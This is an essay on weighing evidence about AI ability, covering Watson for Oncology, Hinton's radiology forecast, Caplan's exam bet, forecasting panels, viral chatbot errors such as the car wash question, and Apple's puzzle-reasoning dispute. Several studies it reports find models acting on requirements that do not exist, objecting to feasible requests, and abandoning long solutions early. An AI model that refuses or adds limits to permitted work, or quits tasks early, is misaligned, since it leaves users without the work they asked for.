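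The plan had some logic, since medical knowledge is also in text and there is more of it than any doctor can read. A person with Watson's range and recall would probably do well in medical school.

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that IBM wanted every patient to get the best care regardless of income or location. But in 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained slides presented by a senior IBM health official the previous summer. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* reports that the slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations." IBM called STAT's account inaccurate and out of date. Fortune (2018) notes that no patients were harmed. IBM said 230 hospitals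 used its cancer and genetics products, but Healthcare Dive describes the number using the cancer product as relatively small. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

The quiz victory was good evidence that Watson could find facts in text. A quiz clue has one short answer that many people have already written down, whereas the choice of cancer treatment depends on the patient's other illnesses, earlier treatments and wishes, and specialists may disagree about it. IBM also had to train the system for this new task, and the victory was not evidence that the training was good. According to *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, IBM's engineers and a New York cancer hospital were blamed in the slides for using a few invented cases instead of real patients' records.

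Scientific American found that hospitals with fewer specialists relied more heavily on the recommendations, and these hospitals were probably the least able to notice a bad one. But the product's failure is weak evidence about medical AI in general, because other developers can train their systems on better data.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at a Toronto conference in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, within five years, or perhaps ten (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that neither of the two other prominent AI researchers on stage objected.

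Hinton had good evidence for part of his prediction. Neural networks had improved very quickly at recognizing objects in photographs, and a scan is also an image. A network can train on far more scans than a radiologist sees in a career.

Hinton's ten years ran out in November 2026. American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025. By then the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 of them, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the number of American radiologists to grow by 26 percent over 30 years. Yet radiology uses AI more than any other medical field, and Knowable Magazine reports that the software matches or exceeds doctors' performance. That may overstate the software's general ability, since such comparisons usually cover particular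 findings on scans that researchers have selected. But Hinton was much closer to the truth about reading images than about the need for radiologists.

Hinton has since told the New York Times that he focused too narrowly on image analysis. He still thinks he was right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed, and he now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy," according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

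His mention of image analysis shows where the reasoning went wrong. A person who reads scans better than most radiologists is almost certainly a radiologist, and can also decide which scan a patient needs, perform image-guided procedures and discuss a puzzling result with a surgeon. Software that reads scans equally well may not be able to do any of those other tasks.

Greater efficiency doesn't have to reduce the number of jobs either. Suppose reading scans takes 60 percent of a radiologist's time and AI halves that. The same work then takes 70 percent as long, so each radiologist can handle about 43 percent more patients. If demand grows by 3.6 percent a year, it will absorb that extra capacity in ten years.

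Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was riskier than his forecast. Radiology training in the United States takes at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, the shortage would have begun around 2021, when the first of his two deadlines passed and hospitals still needed them.

### Caplan's bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, tested AI more carefully than most people who dismiss it. Friends had praised ChatGPT to him, but he suspected that enthusiasts were picking out its best answers, so in January 2023 he gave it a complete exam that his labor economics students had already taken. He had expected a C−, but he reports in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that it scored 31 out of 100. For example, it confused absolute with comparative advantage and missed that licensing car mechanics would reduce their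 number and so raise their wages.

One friend had told Caplan that AI could already beat most of their economics students. The AI's D was fair evidence against that, at least for Caplan's own exam. But he also bet $500 that AI would still not do consistently well six years later. *AI Bet!* sets out the terms he agreed with Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at the institute Epoch AI. By January 30, 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice would take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each. Barnett would win if it got an A on at least five.

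Caplan's main argument was that at least 95 percent of new technologies "grossly" overpromise and underdeliver. If that figure is right, someone who bets against every promising technology at even odds will usually win. A reader replied that the same person would miss every important technology until it was obvious. The larger weakness is that the figure concerns whether technologies live up to their promoters' claims, but Caplan bet on exam grades, and AI could get A's and still disappoint its investors. ChatGPT's D also showed only how good it was in early 2023. To judge how fast such systems were improving, Caplan would have needed results from earlier ones. Another reader pointed out that a few years before, the idea of an AI taking a college admission test had seemed almost laughable.

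OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and it scored 73 on the same exam, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, "Base rates have clearly failed me." Barnett had graded GPT-4's answers separately and, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, also gave it an A, though "not by a huge margin."

Caplan didn't concede, but he put his chance of winning at only 10 to 15 percent. Before GPT-4, he had expected an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If p is the chance of an A on each exam and the exams are independent, Barnett's chance of winning is:

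6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

If p is 50 percent, this is about 11 percent. Caplan's new estimate, which almost reversed the odds after one exam, implies that p is about 90 percent.

Caplan (2023) had wondered whether his first post, which included the answers, was in GPT-4's training data. To check, he gave GPT-4 his latest exam from another course and reported the result in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. GPT-4 got 74 points, and 50 were enough for an A.

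These results refute the idea that AI would need years to get an A on one of Caplan's exams. They don't show that GPT-4 could do an economist's work, just as a bar exam score doesn't show that it could do a lawyer's. They don't even show that it was good at economics exams in general. GPT-4 again got the question about licensing mechanics wrong, and Caplan wrote that it had failed to apply basic supply and demand. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that it scored 4 out of 90 points on questions from recent final exams in a second-year course at the University of Rochester.

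### LeCun's table

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, predicted on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, however powerful the model was. Everyone knows this, but LeCun believed that no text explains it. He based his prediction on a failure he expected rather than one he had seen.

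The best part of this argument is that people seldom write down what everyone knows. Children learn how objects behave by watching and handling them for years before they can read. LeCun also pointed to a real contrast in 2024, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann Lecun* that complex tasks seem easy for computers, but that they can't clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as a ten-year-old can.

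But a model can learn a regularity that no text states. Novels mention glasses that rattle when someone bumps a table, and waiters who carry trays of drinks across a room. A model that learns to predict such sentences may also learn that objects usually move with whatever they rest on. GPT-4 and later chatbots can easily answer LeCun's question.

A right answer is weaker evidence against him than it looks. GPT-4 could also process images, so it was not a clean test of a claim about text. Transcripts of the interview, including the answer, were also soon online, where developers could collect them for training. A better test would vary the question, for example by asking what happens if the table jerks suddenly or if the object is a ball.

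If a model trained only on text could handle many such variations, LeCun would be wrong about this kind of knowledge. He could still be right that AI is "never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text," as quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. Like the photo-captioning program that Brooks described, such a model might still be useless for guiding a robot's hand. The performance of today's leading models doesn't show whether LeCun is right, because most of them also train on images.

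### Forecasts from panels

The Watson, Hinton, Caplan and LeCun predictions are well known partly because they were wrong, so they can't show how often experts are wrong or in which direction. Measuring that requires writing a list of questions in advance and counting every answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, along with *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In late 2025 it asked for predictions of the best score AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 then scored 33 percent, about five years ahead of that forecast. A reader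 noted that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, about three more than the 2026 forecast implied.

The table also includes results from two other groups. In 2022 the Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and related technologies. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, made forecasts for the end of 2025.

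| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | Institute's experts | 14% | At least 33% |
| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 experts | 8.6% likely | Happened |
| The same | 2022 superforecasters | 2.3% likely | Happened |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | The 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | The 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
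| Cybench (cybersecurity) | The 421 | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | The 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | The 421 | 2% | About 0.6% |

The 421 forecasters predicted most of the benchmark results well, perhaps because many of them already expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even so, they predicted only about half the revenue that the three companies reached.

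Most of the errors in the table are underestimates of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

Benjamin Todd, a member of the Institute's panel, found the same pattern when he compared forecasts, including his own, with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and it reached 94 percent by September. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he also notes that most forecasters, himself included,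 were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth so far. He says the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

### The same experts' long timelines

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expect general AI to take decades. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. The median year for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A forecaster who held both views would put the chance of this happening by 2050 at about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5).

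Experts' predictions about a programming test were years too slow, but this doesn't show that their predictions about general AI are decades too slow, because the Institute's definition of general AI is very demanding. The system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. An expert can expect benchmark scores to rise rapidly and still doubt that they are good evidence of how well AI can do whole jobs.

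Short-term accuracy hasn't favored either side. Among the 421 participants, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. In the 2022 group, accuracy on questions that had been resolved was unrelated to beliefs about the risks of the coming century. The experts' underestimates of benchmark progress are some reason to move the 2050 estimate earlier, but they don't show by how much.

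The experts also disagreed a great deal, which the median does not show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Good reasoning and true predictions

Events that a careful forecaster gives a 5 percent chance will sometimes happen, so one bad miss proves little, but several are more informative. The 2022 superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent to the four AI outcomes that the Institute highlights, including the Olympiad gold. If the outcomes were unrelated, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000. But faster progress in AI made all of them more likely. If the least likely outcome happened only when the other three did, the chance of all four would be 2.3 percent. The superforecasters probably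 did misjudge AI, but the evidence is closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

Bad reasoning can also produce a true prediction. In 2016, someone could have correctly predicted that radiologists would keep their jobs, but on the mistaken grounds that computers would never be able to read scans. In the 2022 competition, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change without any reasoning about the subjects.

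Forecasters' explanations are better evidence of how they reasoned than their accuracy scores are. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations available for the Cybench question, on which most people had predicted too low a score. Some forecasters had argued that the test was hard without looking at how fast AI scores were rising, which may be a case of human projection. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in cybersecurity, which was a mistake about the companies rather than the models.

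Todd attributes his misses to two other mistakes, both of which made his forecasts too low. Progress sped up in 2024, but he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Neither mistake involved dismissing AI because it had made a foolish error.

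## Case reports of viral mistakes

Forecasters on expert panels can look up benchmark scores, but most other people have seen few of them. Many have seen a screenshot of a chatbot failing at something easy.

Chatbot mistakes spread most widely when anyone can spot them. Someone asks a question that a child could answer, the chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer, and the person posts a screenshot. The screenshot rarely shows the model's settings or how often it gets the question right, but readers judge the chatbot's overall intelligence from it. A popular chatbot produces many of these screenshots even if its errors are very rare, and the experiments on easy mistakes suggest why people find them persuasive.

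### Letters and glue

In 2024, several leading chatbots said "strawberry" contains two r's. Many people took this as proof that the models could not count or could not think.

Before a language model receives text, a program cuts it into *tokens*, which are common words and pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. If the program cuts "strawberry" into "str," "aw" and "berry," the model receives three numbers, which don't show how many r's the word has. A model can still learn spellings from text in which people spell words out. It usually counts better if it first writes the word one letter at a time, because each letter is then its own token. Tokens are probably not the only cause of the mistake, since models could often spell "strawberry" correctly and still miscount its r's.

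In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results for everyone in the United States. A user searched for how to stop cheese sliding off pizza, and the summary suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The advice came from a joke someone posted on the forum Reddit 11 years earlier. Google's system found web pages related to the search, and a language model summarized them. The summary was fairly accurate to its source, but the system failed to recognize that the source was a joke. In response, Google limited the use of forum posts in its summaries. It also said that some other absurd summaries in circulation were fake.

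The two mistakes look equally stupid, but they predict different failures. A model that miscounts the r's may also have trouble with anagrams or with writing a sentence that avoids the letter "e." A search summary that recommends glue may also repeat other jokes and hoaxes, especially on subjects that few serious pages cover. Better sources wouldn't have fixed the miscounting, and a model that could see individual letters might still have repeated the glue recipe.

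### The car wash question

*洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), published on February 13 by the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reported that a ChatGPT screenshot from X had spread around the world. The user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 meters away. ChatGPT's answer was to walk, because the distance was short and the car might get dirty on the way. Some readers tried the question, got the same answer and concluded that GPT was getting worse, while others got the right answer. A Taiwanese influencer who tried Google's Gemini got the answer to drive, along with a question about whether he planned to wash the car by telekinesis.

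Two days later, a user of the social network Mastodon posted that four assistants had all recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News. The repair-shop question at the beginning is the same puzzle with a different errand.

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two common reactions. Skeptics took the answer as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all. Defenders blamed the person asking, and one called the question a "stupid and unclear example."

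Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one service, asked 53 of them the car wash question. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that on a single run, 11 said to drive, the right answer, and 42 said to walk. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. Opper also had a polling company ask 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent said to drive.

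All the models had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field for their reasoning, so they couldn't ask where the car was. Opper left every other setting at the provider's default. Some models work through a problem at length by default and others answer almost at once, so the results partly reflect these default settings. Such details are easily lost in news coverage. Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială*, a Romanian news report, incorrectly stated that the models had not been forced to choose.

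The single run gave a good estimate of the overall success rate, which was 21 percent on that run and 20 percent over the next ten. It was much less reliable for individual models. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first run and wrong on all ten that followed, while GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten. Sonar's one correct answer didn't show understanding, because it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters.

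The human result is lower than most people would expect. If everyone who paid attention had answered correctly and the rest had picked at random, the rest would have to make up 57 percent of the 10,000 people. That seems too high, so some people who were paying attention probably got the question wrong. Nobody would conclude from this mistake that they don't know how a car wash works.

Wunderlich draws a broad conclusion about the models, asking how they can handle business logic or work with many steps if most of them can't reliably handle this question. He recommends giving models better examples and background information, and Opper sells tools for doing this. The results are still useful, but the test included no business tasks, so they can't show whether models can handle such work.

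### Distance and goal

One sentence might have some peculiarity that confuses models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote six versions of the car wash question and six each of two similar ones, about filling the tank at a gas station 50 meters away and replacing a flat tire at a shop 80 meters away. They tested seven models that anyone can download. Instead of letting the models write an answer, the researchers added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

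score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

Six of the seven models favored walking in every version of the car wash question. Across all three scenarios, these six favored driving on only 9 of 108 prompts. On a scale where positive scores favor walking, their average car wash scores ranged from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1 for walking) to 13.8 (about a million to one). Bad luck in picking the next word can't explain odds like these.

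The answer to the flat-tire question is debatable because driving on a flat can ruin the wheel. Excluding that question makes the result worse for the models, which favored driving on only 3 of the remaining 72 prompts.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that fully took account of the goal would favor driving to the car wash at any distance. What the researchers found was closer to this:

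car wash score at distance d ≈ coffee shop score at distance d − a constant

So the goal only shifted the scores toward driving by a roughly fixed amount. Qwen3-32B, for example, switched to driving at 5 kilometers for coffee and at 2 kilometers for the car wash. At 50 or 100 meters, the short distance outweighed this shift. Changing or hiding the distance also moved every model toward driving, while changing or hiding the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. The size of this difference depended heavily on the replacement wording, so the researchers treat it as only a rough indication.

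The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving in all six versions of the car wash question, but its score still depended on distance. It favored walking only weakly even when the coffee shop was 10 meters away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to produce the right answer. In Opper's test, where it wrote out its reasoning, it was right once in ten tries.

These scores measure a model's immediate reaction, because it had no chance to reason before answering. GPT-OSS-20B favored walking to the coffee shop even when it was 100 kilometers away, though it might not recommend that in a normal conversation.

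### When the right answer proves little

A model can also get the car wash question right by favoring driving in general. To catch this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the hidden requirement. For instance, someone may need a vehicle to move a couch but can carry a lamp. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the best action in each version. In July 2026, the researchers gave the pairs to ten models, seven times each, using a forced-choice format and the default reasoning settings.

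The table shows how often some of the models chose the action that meets the requirement. The first two columns cover questions where the requirement applies, so higher is better. The last covers questions where it doesn't, so lower is better.

| | Object has to be at the destination | All hidden requirements | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99% | 17% |
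| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 94% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | not reported | 96% | 10% |

A model that always chose the couch-moving vehicle would get 100 percent in all three columns. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed every real requirement but also acted on many that didn't exist. All ten models acted on nonexistent requirements more often than they missed real ones, which a viral question about a car wash would never have revealed. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

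### Knowledge the models didn't use

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the 33 models that never got the question right in Opper's test. Jo's experiments show that it could reach the correct answer, although Wunderlich wrote that this answer "isn't accessible" to such models. Asked about a car wash 100 meters away with no other instructions, Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 times. When Jo told it to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it was right 17 times out of 20. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

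Supplying more facts helped less. When told that the user's Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, the model answered correctly only 6 times out of 20. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected 95 percent of its original wrong answers, though that question nearly reveals the answer.

The improvement was also fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) found that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the same short instructions. Inside the much longer instructions of Jo's interview-coaching product, it was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. The long version encouraged the model to state its conclusion first. In one case it recommended walking, then correctly worked out in its explanation that the car had to be there.

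In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues call this kind of failure *salience bias*. A prominent detail, often a number, leads the model to start calculating, and the model overlooks something the task requires. The car wash is only an illustration. Their test has 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station, surrounded by figures that could prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8 percent of the time, and eight models did so less than 30 percent of the time.

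Those figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had failed. Every request is also impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues found that telling models to check first whether a request is feasible greatly improved their results, but some of that improvement could come from models objecting more often whether or not there is a problem. On Li and colleagues' pairs, which would reveal such indiscriminate objections, only one of 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small.

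Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but the task's framing suppresses it. They retested four models on requests where the models had noticed the problem but carried on anyway. When the new question named the problem or asked about it without the surrounding task, the models got it right more than 90 percent of the time. This is good evidence about those cases, but it is unsurprising, since the models had already noticed the problem. The researchers did not retest the models on requests where their answers showed no sign of noticing, which made up 29 to 60 percent of answers, depending on the model.

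### Thinking time and newer models

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said that the models that fail are usually small or have "thinking", a setting that lets a model work through a problem before it answers, switched off. Christopher Horrocks's results in *The Carwash Test, Part II* partly support this. He recorded 89 answers from consumer chatbots between March and May 2026, and 34 were wrong. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with thinking off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. But Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 failed even with thinking on. These results come from one person, who tried most settings only once.

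With thinking off, the four GPT models also gave the same wrong answer word for word. Horrocks infers that they share a response path. Whatever the cause, someone who saw all four answers would have had much less evidence than four independent answers would provide.

Newer models may also pass because they have seen the question before. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says the puzzle no longer works because models have learned it from the internet. One answer in a later Opper poll mentioned which earlier models had passed the test. But in another poll, *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.5 still chose walking, while Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving. GPT-5.2, which was wrong all ten times in February, chose driving in a further Opper poll. A single vote isn't enough to tell whether GPT-5.2 had learned the answer, had different settings or was lucky.

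Variants are a better test of newer models than the original question. In July, Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car. On average, the models chose to drive only 46 percent of the time. The test does not cover models released since then.

### A missing ability or a trick

As the defenders point out, asking "walk or drive?" suggests that both are possible and that distance should decide. People also rarely ask questions with obvious answers, so a charitable listener might look for a reading in which walking makes sense, such as that the car is already at the car wash. In *The Car Wash Test*, thinkingaides replies that a listener should assume ordinary circumstances unless told otherwise: the car is with its owner, it runs, and the owner wants it washed. That seems the better reading, and most people in Opper's survey chose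 it. The models' explanations don't suggest a different reading either, since they mostly recommended walking to save fuel.

Even a trick question can expose a real weakness. The gas station and tire questions had the same effect on the models, and human raters had agreed on the answers to the 100 pairs before any model saw them, so ambiguity in the original question doesn't explain these results.

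The skeptics are right that something is missing. Some models have the knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash, but they don't reliably use it unless something in the instructions makes them state the goal. This failure still matters to users, who can't be expected to know which questions need special instructions.

Horrocks goes further, arguing on the website for his project, *The Carwash Test*, that a system that can put together a legal brief but fails this question has demonstrated only pattern-matching that resembles reasoning. But the same model can fail with thinking off and pass with it on, and the pass would be hard to explain if the failure proved that the model couldn't reason. Both results fit the more modest conclusion that, under some settings, the model answers without working out what the errand is for.

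### What a repeated failure predicts

If a model keeps failing the car wash question, and also fails when the car wash becomes a gas station or a tire shop, a user can reasonably expect it to make mistakes on other errands that require bringing something.

GPT-5.4's results show how narrow such a weakness can be. When an object had to be at the destination, the model chose correctly 47 percent of the time. On the other four kinds of hidden requirement, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service or an item too heavy to carry, it was right essentially every time. All five kinds of question had the same format and were about equally easy for people. A weakness that doesn't extend even to the other four kinds can hardly be strong evidence about programming or mathematics. Nate, who writes a newsletter about AI, watched GPT-5.4 fail the car wash question in March with thinking on. He declined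 to judge the whole model by that failure because he had found it better than Claude Opus 4.6 at some other work.

The car wash failure should count for more when the work resembles it. A company that wants GPT-5.4 to plan deliveries, where goods and vehicles have to be in the right place, should take the 47 percent result seriously and test the model on its own routes. The failure is very weak evidence about how well the model would review contracts.

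## The dispute over a puzzle test of reasoning models

Specialists also disagree about what a failure shows. In June 2025, six researchers at Apple reported that leading AI models failed completely on some simple puzzles once the puzzles passed a certain size. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning." Critics replied that the test itself caused the poor performance, which did not show that the models lacked competence.

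The programmer Simon Willison thought the paper resembled a more thorough version of the trick questions that people share online (Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*). The paper's puzzles have a clear advantage over a viral riddle because researchers can make them larger one step at a time and see where a model starts to fail.

### The experiment

The Apple team used four puzzles:

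- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, actors and the agents who represent them share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
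- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The researchers compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and no model could use tools. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if any move was wrong.

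On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their limits on output length.

### How small errors add up

To move ten disks, a solver first moves the top nine to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then puts the nine back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one more. One disk takes one move, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

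If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it will complete the puzzle with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

The table compares this formula with results from Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*. They gave six models 30 puzzles of each size. Some of their percentages can't come from exactly 30 puzzles, so the last two columns are approximate.

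| Disks | Moves | If 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% of moves are right | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 74% | 82% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 41% | 55% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 8% | 16% |

A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would solve almost every five-disk puzzle but fail most ten-disk puzzles, with no change in its ability. A collapse in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that reasoning has broken down.

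However, the formula is too simple. If the error rate were constant, a 98 percent success rate at five disks would imply about 85 percent at eight, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 41 percent, so its errors must become more frequent in longer solutions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that this also happens in other long tasks, partly because models make more mistakes when the text they are working from contains their own earlier mistakes, though thinking reduces this effect.

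Measuring models by the number of disks they can handle also understates progress. A model that gets 99 percent of moves right has an even chance of completing 69 moves in a row. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing 693, which is ten times as many moves but only enough for about three more disks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random token choice caused the collapse. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18 percent when it picked tokens randomly as usual. This rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but small errors could still have built up, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

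### Whether the models ran out of room

The best-known reply came within days from Alex Lawsen, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models couldn't fit their answers into the space allowed. His first version wrongly assumed that the models kept repeating the whole list of moves as they reasoned, and he corrected it after other people pointed out the mistake.

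At about 10 tokens a move, the list of moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4 percent of the limit. Twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, so the limit made only puzzles with thirteen or more disks impossible. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those puzzles. They add that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten disks.

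In his revised argument, Lawsen says that models stop early to avoid overly long answers. He quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long." Igbinedion and colleagues tested this by having other models search the written reasoning for such remarks. They attributed 73 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures to giving up, and 66 percent of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 11 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Lawsen's explanation therefore fits the two reasoning models Apple studied most closely much better than it fits some others.

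These percentages are rough, since the detector's results differed from human readers' judgments about a fifth of the time. Giving up was also not always a mistake. Igbinedion and colleagues asked for each move as a full sentence, which takes Claude models about 25 tokens, so a twelve-disk solution would need over 100,000 tokens when the limit was 64,000.

A model that stops after writing that a solution is too long might have failed even if it had continued. To test this, the researchers trained a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful reasoning that contained no complaints about length. At seven disks, the rate of complaints fell by nearly half, but the model solved only two of 30 puzzles, up from one. This model did tend to avoid long answers, but that tendency accounted for very few of its failures.

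Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the length problem in another way. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, and they concluded that it has an intrinsic weakness in such problems. But splitting up the answer doesn't reduce the number of moves the model must get right, so errors could have built up as before.

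### Impossible river crossings

Lawsen's second objection was correct. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of actors and agents, but the Apple team had tested such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. The team has since dropped those puzzles. It says its finding stands because the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

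Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the models Apple tested. It had little trouble with a boat for two, or with a boat for four and as many as 100 pairs. With a boat for three, it struggled with four pairs and especially with five.

The 100-pair crossing, which they describe as a highly complex task that would challenge people, is long but not hard to plan. Two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings without ever separating anyone from their own agent. Inferring from success on this puzzle that the model is good at planning would overestimate the model. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three is a better test of planning, because it has very few solutions and no such obvious pattern.

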